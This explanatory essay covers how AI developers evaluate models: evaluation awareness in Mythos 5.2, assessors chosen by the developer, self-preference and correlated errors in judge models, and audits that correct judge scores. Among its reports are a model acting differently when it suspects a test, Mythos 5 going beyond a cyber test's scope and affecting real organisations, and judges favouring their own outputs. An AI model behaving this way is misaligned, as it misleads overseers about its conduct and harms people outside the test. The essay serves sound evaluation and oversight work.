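Outside critics have also questioned what Anthropic concludes from its tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) looks at whether Mythos 5.2 knows when it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined the audit transcripts, and a judge scored the findings. The judge found that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

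Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed when it suspected a test. If the model behaves better at those times, even an accurate and fully independent judge will report better conduct than users will get. Anthropic had suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Opus 4.8 and found only moderate effects on behaviour. cheema wants to know the direction and size of the effect for the new model.

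A developer may also decide what an ambiguous result from its own tests means. In September, Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run political influence campaigns on simulated social media. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and because Claude had simulated the campaign's targets, whose reactions might differ from those of real people.

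That is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to reassuring results from simulated users. Here the doubt led the developer to choose the less serious classification for its own model.

Mowshowitz disputes a similar decision by Anthropic, that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for risks from automated AI research. A few days before that decision, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should state in advance what result would cross a threshold. He agrees with other conclusions in the card, including that the risk from misalignment is low.

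### Assessors chosen by the developer

METR could publish its own estimate because Anthropic gave it access to internal information. Its earlier work for the system cards was more limited. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. METR wrote the summary without payment, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) describes the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2, but refers readers to its later assessment, which used much more internal information.

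In October 2026, Anthropic announced closer access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's summaries for the system cards | METR staff inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
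| Access | Mostly information that Anthropic supplied, plus limited testing | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over the text | Anthropic could review and edit; METR approved the result | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Timing | Anthropic published the text in its system card | No veto over publication | OpenAI can request a delay |

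Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

The developer picks these assessors, much as an author nominates reviewers. They are real organisations with reputations to protect, and readers know about the relationship, so the fair comparison is with an honest nominee. But nominees' modest leniency may not carry over to AI assessors. Measuring any leniency would require two assessors to examine the same model with equal access, only one of them chosen by the developer.

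The new terms improve on ordinary peer review by letting the assessor see more. A journal's reviewer normally reads only what the author submits and can't tell whether the author left out a failed experiment. An assessor with an employee's access can look for results that the developer has not published. The ban on vetoes also matters, because a developer with a veto could let only favourable reports appear.

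A developer that can redact or delay a report keeps some control over it. A redaction can protect a trade secret without changing the conclusion, but it can also remove the evidence readers need to check that conclusion. A delay does little harm to a general study of a company's practices, but it matters more if the report concerns a new model and appears only after the model's release.

The developer's power to choose its assessors again next year may influence them more than either of these. METR received no payment for its work on the system cards, which removes one incentive to please Anthropic, but an assessor that loses access can't do the work. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, so a bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by invitation.

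These safety tests also have no equivalent of a journal editor, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether a finding should stop a release. Publishing the findings partly makes up for this, because critics such as Mowshowitz can then compare an assessor's figures with the company's decision.

COPE advises including a reviewer whom the author did not suggest, but this is difficult before a model's release, when nobody can test it without the developer's help. Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, come closest to filling this role. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the institute's tests of Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and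 took actions that affected real people and organisations.

The institute published its own report in August. In October, Anthropic published its investigation alongside another independent report, so readers could compare Anthropic's account with one it had not written. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

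## Hiding the author and adding other judges

Outside testers can't regrade every answer each time a developer changes a model, so judge models still do most routine grading. To make a verdict depend less on who wrote the work, journals commonly hide the author's name from the reviewer and ask more than one reviewer. A developer can easily do both with judge models.

Hiding the author's name and adding a second reviewer would not have stopped Hyung-In Moon. A reviewer who wrote the paper already knows whose it is, and a second reviewer is no check if the author controls both accounts. A model judging its own answer in a new conversation has no record of having written it and can only infer the author from a label or the text. Hiding the author might therefore work better on a model than on a person reviewing their own paper.

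### Removing the name

Some grading systems tell the judge whose work it is reading, for example when a model reviews and improves its own draft. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* measured the effect of such a label separately from that of writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received 200 ready-made story elements, such as an event or a character, and picked the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. Because the models wrote nothing, a judge could not recognise anyone's wording. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model for 50.7% of the sets, compared with 10% for guessing.

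The same ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Much of this difference was deserved, because models that chose well received high scores from nearly every judge. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost every set similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. It was 0.18 with those two judges included, although a second analysis of all ten, which let the preference vary by judge, found no significant average effect. The preference varied a lot between judges in that analysis, so an average near zero doesn't rule out bias in any particular judge.

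For the second experiment, the researchers made 40 pairs for each judge, using some sets more than once. Each pair contained one of the judge's own sets and another model's set that the judge had given a similar score. The judge scored every set under two descriptions, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when described as the judge's own, whether or not that was true. Who had actually chosen the set made a difference of only 0.02 points.

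Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A developer therefore can't correct for a label by subtracting a fixed amount, but can remove the label for free, which works at least as well.

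### Changing the wording

A judge may still recognise its own style when answers are unlabelled. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise that style. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and gave a short reason for each choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's when exactly one of the two was correct. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

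The disguise was very light. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Mahbub and Feng report these results for four of the judges, in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong:

| Judge | Correct verdicts, original wording | Correct verdicts, two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
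| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

All four improved by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the first three still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Some of those choices were probably guesses.

The synonyms did not seem to work by making the answers worse. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality. The change also affected judges much less when neither answer was their own.

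Developers should still check how the disguise affects verdicts when the judge's own answer is correct. When Mahbub and Feng included such cases, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 points. A strong model's own answer is usually correct, so making it favor that answer less can cause more wrong verdicts than it prevents.

The same approach worked on code, where a separate model rewrote programs in a different style without changing their output. When Llama-3.3-70B judged its own incorrect programs against GPT-4o's, its share of correct verdicts rose from 39% to 50%. Against Phi-3.5 Mini's programs, the share stayed at 13%.

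Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judge recognised its own answer more often and favoured its own wrong answers more strongly, which suggests that style was not its only cue. They think that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. The judge may also have weakened the other answer while rewriting it, since it was restating a conclusion it had rejected.

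A further test suggests that style and agreement both matter. The researchers showed each judge its own choice with the other model's reasoning, and the other model's correct choice with reasoning the judge had written. The three stronger judges became more willing to pick the correct choice when the reasoning was their own, while the two weaker ones became less willing.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't help when the judge shares the answer's mistake. Suppose an answer falsely claims that salt clears ice at any temperature, and the judge has learned the same claim. A developer could delete the author's name, swap two words, or have another model rewrite the sentence as "However low the temperature, more salt will do the job," and the judge would still pass it. A rewrite that corrected the claim would change the answer being graded. The mistake doesn't depend on authorship, since the judge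 would also pass the sentence if a person had written it. Catching it requires a judge that has not learned the false claim, which is the main reason to add other judges.

### What an unlimited panel still gets wrong

A majority vote removes most mistakes if the judges make them independently. One judge that is right 80% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 100 verdicts. A panel of nine such judges makes about two, and a large enough panel makes almost none.

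Shared mistakes put a limit on this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the error that remains however many judges vote:

error of an unlimited majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

- p is the probability that a single judge is right, which must be above 0.5.
- ρ (rho) measures how much of what sways one judge also sways the others. At 0 the judges err independently, and near 1 they all err together.
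- Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
- Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, because 80% of the curve lies below 0.84.

The formula comes from a simple model of judging. Each judge has a score for how badly an answer misleads it, and errs when the score exceeds Φ⁻¹(p). The score has two parts:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × E

W is the same for every judge on the panel, and E is different for each. Both follow the standard bell curve. In a very large panel, E pushes half the judges towards a mistake and half away from one. The majority is therefore wrong when the shared part, √ρ × W, alone exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), and the formula gives the probability of that.

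For judges that are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.1, 0.84 divided by √0.1 is 2.66. Only 0.4% of the bell curve lies below −2.66. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation ρ | Error of one judge | Error of an unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 17% |
| Near 1 | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.6, even a panel of a million judges would get 14 in 100 verdicts wrong. As the correlation nears 1, the panel's advantage over a single judge disappears.

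The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, but real panels vary more. The formula also applies separately to answers that deserve to pass and answers that deserve to fail, since a judge may be good at one kind and poor at the other. Voting increases errors on types of answers that most judges get wrong. If each judge catches a certain false claim only 40% of the time, the majority of a large panel of independent judges will almost always pass it.

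### How alike the judges' mistakes are

Li and Hai measured these correlations with 28 language models. The models approved or rejected 1,557 items with known answers:

- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence;
- 400 solutions to maths problems, half with an arithmetic error that the researchers had planted;
- 357 short programs, 157 of them altered so that they failed a test;
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

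Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. Three of the four votes used a setting that makes the model's output partly random, as a developer would to get several opinions from one model.

Those repeated votes were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 between two votes from the same model. Taking the majority of three reduced the researchers' measure of loss by only 0.001. Pairs of downloadable models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, an unlimited panel of judges that are each right 80% of the time still errs 14% of the time, as shown in the table.

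Sampling one model repeatedly is like accepting reports from several accounts that one author controls, where the editor mistakes one person's opinion for several. A developer who discloses the repeated sampling isn't being deceitful, but a reader who sees "majority of three verdicts" may still assume the verdicts are independent. Repetition can smooth out random variation, such as a score that varies between 3 and 4 out of 5, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

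The judges in this experiment answered with a single word. In a smaller test, five models reasoned before voting on the factual claims. The correlation between repeated votes from the same model fell to 0.80, still well above the 0.38 between different models on the same task. Reasoning therefore adds some variety to the votes, but less than using a different model does.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli's measure converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

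effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their recorded errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Simulated panels of ten people, built from the human labels, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

This r is calculated from the judges' right and wrong verdicts, whereas the ρ in Li and Hai's formula describes the hidden scores behind those verdicts. Because r is smaller than ρ, using it in the formula would make a panel look better than it is. For judges that are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37, so the two studies found similar amounts of shared error.

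Kohli's panel gained little or nothing over its best member:

| Task | Nine judges, majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

A developer without labelled items would not know which judge was best, so a panel may still be the safer choice. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that a panel's size matters less than how much its members' errors depend on one another.

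Agreement among judges can mislead for the same reason. In Kohli's first collection, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was only the most popular one among the human labellers. But even on the items where at least 80% of labellers agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to just 2.7 independent ones.

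Methods that pull judges' ratings towards the average have the same limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus of ten judges. On 100 prompts that people had also rated, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This gain comes from removing individual judges' quirks. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the consensus becomes a "bias average" and their method may reinforce that bias.

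### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much more two models agreed than their accuracy alone would predict. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

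*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in other data, using 71 models from one public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even when the models came from different companies.

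*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Five small downloadable models were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

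Wrong labels may explain some of this. A judge that scores 92% disagrees with the label on 8 items in 100. If three of those labels are wrong, every good judge will be marked wrong on the same three. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference to the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels have little effect. The effect would be larger for accurate judges.

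Forecasting gives a more extreme figure that is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But an event that surprises everyone produces a large error in the same direction for every forecaster, even if they worked independently, so the 0.77 overstates how much the models share. The human figures also come from other research.

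Excluding a model from the panel that judges it is not enough to prevent biased scores, because judges also favor other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% right against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own received higher scores than their accuracy explained, regardless of which company had made them.

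### How much the family matters

If models of one family shared far more mistakes than unrelated ones, a developer could build a good panel by picking one judge from each company. Researchers disagree about whether they do:

| Study | What it compared | Effect of belonging to the same family or company |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | How often two models pick the same wrong option | 6.6 points more for the same company, and 7.6 more for the same architecture |
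| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | The same | 2.2 points more for the same company |
| Kohli | Correlation of errors | 0.05 higher on sentence pairs, 0.11 higher on choosing the better answer |
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation of errors, ten small judges | 0.08 lower on one dataset, 0.19 higher on another |
| Li and Hai | Correlation on items that should fail | 0.06 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.20 lower to 0.06 higher |

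Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Kim and colleagues compared which wrong options models chose, which can reveal a common origin that a right-or-wrong comparison misses. They also studied hundreds of models, some very closely related. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models in the same family can also differ greatly in size and skill, so their mistakes may have little in common.

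Models from different companies can also be closely linked. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9.

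Model family seems to be a poor guide to which judges will complement one another. Sharing a family is still a good reason not to let a judge grade a candidate, because Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. A developer can exclude every judge from the candidate's family, then use measurements to choose among the rest.

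### Choosing the judges

The first step is to exclude from judging every model related to any candidate, including models linked only through training data. Adding unrelated judges to a related one dilutes its favouritism without removing it. If one judge in three gives a candidate 6 undeserved points, the average is still 2 points too high.

The next step is to have all the remaining judges grade the same items with known answers. Suppose two judges each get 60 of 300 items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12. If both are wrong on 36, the correlation between their errors is

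(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

where 0.12 is the share of items that both got wrong and 0.20 is each judge's error rate.

Hossain and colleagues suggest about 100 trusted labels. That may be too few for accurate judges, because a judge that is right 92% of the time would make only eight mistakes. Kohli's estimates settled at around 200 items, but those judges were wrong on about a third of them. A developer testing accurate judges needs more items or harder ones.

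Judges with weakly correlated errors can still make a poor panel. A judge that guesses, for example, makes errors unrelated to the other judges' but contributes nothing. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, the panel of eleven was right in 91.5% of cases, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right in 93.3%. On another, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The developer should therefore also measure the accuracy of each panel's majority vote and compare it with that of the best single judge, on labelled items that were not used to choose the judges.

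Ten votes on one answer are also not independent evidence, so a developer comparing two candidates should count each answer once. In one test, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 answer pairs, with ten votes on each pair. A calculation that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

Running every judge on every answer takes a lot of computation. *CyclicJudge* (2026) avoids most of it by assigning judges in turn, which recovers the panel's average score with one verdict per answer. Suppose judge A scores 6 points above the panel's average, B scores 1 point below it and C scores 5 points below it. If A grades everything, the result is 6 points too high however many answers there are. If each judge grades a third of the answers, the three differences cancel out.

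Shuffling the questions first makes the assignment random, so one judge doesn't get all the programming questions. Every candidate should have the same judge on the same question, or one candidate may get the lenient judge more often. Random assignment also stops a developer from sending difficult answers to a lenient judge, much as conferences use it to keep reviewers from picking their friends' papers. But the developer can still choose a lenient pool, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that the whole pool shares.

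When a wrong pass is costly, each answer needs several votes, which the developer can get by drawing judges at random from the pool. The developer then has to decide how many approvals an answer needs. Li and Hai choose the threshold with the lowest loss:

loss = share of good answers rejected + κ × share of bad answers passed

κ (kappa) is the number of bad answers for each good one, multiplied by the cost of a wrong pass relative to a wrong rejection. If one answer in five is bad, there is a quarter of a bad answer for each good one. If a wrong pass also costs 16 times as much as a wrong rejection, κ is 4. An invented panel of five judges might give these results on labelled items:

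| Approvals needed | Good answers rejected | Bad answers passed | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 2 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 20% | **0.26** | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 4 of 5 | 14% | 14% | 0.28 | **0.42** | 0.70 |
| 5 of 5 | 30% | 9% | 0.39 | 0.48 | **0.66** |

A simple majority is best when κ is 1, four approvals when it is 2, and unanimity when it is 4. In Li and Hai's experiments, choosing the threshold this way reduced the loss by 15.7% compared with always using a majority. About four-fifths of that gain came from taking the costs into account while still assuming independent errors, and the rest came from allowing for shared errors.

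Requiring every judge to approve an answer protects less than it seems to when judges share blind spots. Five independent judges that each pass a fifth of bad answers would all pass the same bad answer about 0.03% of the time, compared with 9% in the table. Li and Hai also show that if judges err together more on bad answers than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight judges out of nine. A developer who requires unanimity should still have people check a random sample of the answers that every judge passed.

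## Anchoring verdicts to answers the model cannot influence

If every judge model on a panel has learned the same false claim, such as that salt melts ice at any temperature, more votes will not expose the mistake. The developer therefore needs some verdicts that don't depend on a judge model's output. A program can check the answers, the developer can plant errors and see whether the judge catches them, or people can grade a random sample.

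### Running the code and checking the proof

A set of tests gives the same result whoever wrote the code, and running it takes very little effort compared with writing it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how developers produce tests in bulk from the history of software projects. They take a past change that repaired a fault, separate the repair from the tests that came with it, and restore the faulty version. The candidate model then has to repair the fault, and it succeeds if its code passes the tests.

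In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because a correct proof of an easier theorem would also pass.

Tests can pass a wrong solution, or fail a correct one because they expect something the task never mentioned. Wrong passes do the most harm in training, where the model earns a reward for any solution that passes. *SpecBench* (2026) measured wrong passes by giving coding agents one set of tests and holding back another. In a database task, the visible tests ran three commands one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Every model could pass the visible tests on every task, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap was larger for complex tasks and weaker models.

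A developer can rerun a candidate's program thousands of times. Peer review has only a partial counterpart to this. Some journals rerun an author's analysis code, but no editor can rerun a clinical trial to check a paper.

### Planting errors with known verdicts

A developer can test a judge on answers that can't be checked by running code, such as an explanation of why salt melts ice. The developer takes a correct explanation, changes "salt stops working at about −21 °C" to "salt works in any cold", and mixes both versions in with the ordinary answers. The judge should pass the correct version and fail the altered one. The correct versions are essential, because a judge that failed everything would catch every planted error.

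*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a way to make such pairs for questions that a model answers from supplied documents. A model picks one value that the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that states it, so that the old answer becomes wrong. Further checks discard pairs in which the documents still reveal the old value or the answer hasn't really changed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) adds changes that should not affect the verdict, such as a new layout or a paraphrase.

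Researchers have also planted errors to test human reviewers. In one experiment, they sent three papers, altered to include nine major errors, to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the reviewers found about three on average, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found at most one. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment with eight planted errors in which no reviewer found more than five.

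An editor can't do this often, because each test takes hours of volunteers' time and a reviewer who learns of the trick will be on guard next time. A judge model's weights stay the same between runs, so a developer can repeat the test as often as necessary. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used 720 maths solutions, each in an untouched version and four versions with different errors, which made 3,600 items for each of three judges. Some errors changed the reasoning but not the final answer, so a judge could catch them only by checking the steps.

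In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), about 1,000 judge calls took minutes and cost almost nothing. The study also shows how a known verdict can expose a fault in the software around the judge. In the first run, a very small model appeared to have given no incorrect answers, although the researchers had read some. Their script searched the judge's replies for the word "correct", so it also matched "incorrect".

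In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, ranging from typos to percentages that added up to more than 100. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37%. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors when it could only read the paper and 91% when it could also run code. Three models from different companies decided whether each review had found each error, so the scoring still relied on judge models, though for a much easier question than whether a paper is sound.

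For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, at a cost of about $0.30 per paper, and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A good set of planted errors should therefore include missing material as well as false statements.

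Planted errors are a weak test for favouritism, because a judge could catch every altered number and still pass the mistakes it shares with its own model family. The developer should therefore add real mistakes by the judge's own model, collected from tasks with ground truth. Stable verdicts don't show that a judge is grading correctly either. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges with small changes like these, warns that a judge can pass every such test and still apply the wrong rubric.

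A model may also recognise the items, because once a developer publishes them, later models can learn the right verdicts in training. Litvak published his set anyway because making a new one from ten other papers is easy. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) says that a web search can't directly turn up an invented error, but that its benchmark could still be exploited. A system that found the original paper, for instance, could compare the two versions. Zubeldia and colleagues took the safer course of choosing papers newer than the training data of every model they used. Planted items should also look like ordinary ones, since a model that suspects a test may judge more carefully than usual.

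### Correcting a judge with a human-graded sample

Planted errors can't show how many of a candidate's real answers are wrong, so people have to grade some of those answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Many researchers do this, report that the judge agrees well with people, and then use the judge's scores unchanged.

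The sample can do more than that. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses it to correct the score:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate) on the sample

The term in brackets estimates how far the judge is off. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the corrected rate is right on average however poor the judge is, although a poor judge makes it less precise. This result requires the regraded answers to be a random sample, because a developer who picks them can also influence the size of the correction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which two models people compare next.

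Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows why good agreement is no substitute for the correction. Arawjo averaged the scores that six judge models from six providers gave to 860 student essays on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average had what is conventionally called "substantial" agreement with trained raters. A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the raters' own scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples, the uncorrected version produced a false finding every time, compared with 3.7% of the time for the corrected version.

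Each candidate needs its own sample. A cheaper method estimates the judge's error rates once and applies them to every candidate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Here r is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and s is the share of bad answers that it fails. The formula still works if the human-graded sample contains a different mix of good and bad answers from the full set. But using the same r and s for every candidate assumes that the judge treats all candidates alike, which a judge with self-preference does not do.

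Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the shared correction increased the judge's error. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model restored the right order but overshot, putting Gemma 3 14.9 points ahead. Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, and no correction works well with such a judge. A second judge, Gemma 4, also put Gemma 3 behind, although the two are from the same family. A developer who assumed that judges always favour their own family, and lowered Gemma 3's score to compensate, would have made the error worse.

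Journals have no routine equivalent of the human-graded sample. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* tests one in a simulation. Years may pass before anyone tries to replicate a finding, so the simulated auditors looked for visible mistakes instead, such as a trial that reported different outcomes from those in its plan. By contrast, a developer already has every answer the candidate model gave, and a person can often grade one in minutes.

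### One audit from start to finish

In this invented audit, a judge model grades 1,000 answers by a candidate model from its own family and passes 80% of them. People regrade 200 of these answers, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the candidate's name. They find that the judge wrongly passed 24 and wrongly failed 4.

The judge therefore passed 20 answers too many in 200, or 10 points. The corrected pass rate is 80 − 10 = 70%.

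To find the margin of error, count each wrong pass as 1, each wrong fail as −1 and every other answer as 0. The average is 20/200 = 0.10, and the average of the squares is 28/200 = 0.14. The variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, which gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.13 / 200) = 0.05

or 5 points. Allowing for the luck of which 1,000 questions the developer asked barely changes it.

The human grades alone would have given 70% with a margin of about 6 points, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts add some precision but not much. Arawjo gives a formula for how much:

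effective human grades = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human grades, N is the number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human grades. If the judge also passed 80% of the sample, ρ² is about 0.43, and the 200 human grades are as informative as about 300 would be alone. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2.

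So far, the audit has shown that the judge is lenient, but it may be lenient to everyone. The developer repeats the procedure with a candidate that has no known link to the judge:

| | Judge's own family | Unrelated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on 1,000 answers | 80% | 76% |
| Wrong passes among 200 regraded | 24 | 14 |
| Wrong fails among 200 regraded | 4 | 6 |
| Correction | 10 points (±5) | 4 points (±4) |
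| Corrected pass rate | 70% | 72% |

The 6-point difference between the corrections is the sign of favouritism. The other 4 points are leniency that the unrelated candidate also received. The two margins of error combine to √(5.0² + 4.3²) = 6.6 points, so the difference could be anything from about −1 to 13 points. Because this range includes zero, the audit suggests favouritism but does not establish it. Regrading about 500 answers per candidate would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points.

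The judge scored its relative 4 points ahead, but after the audit's corrections it was 2 points behind, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The developer therefore has no basis for announcing that its model is better.

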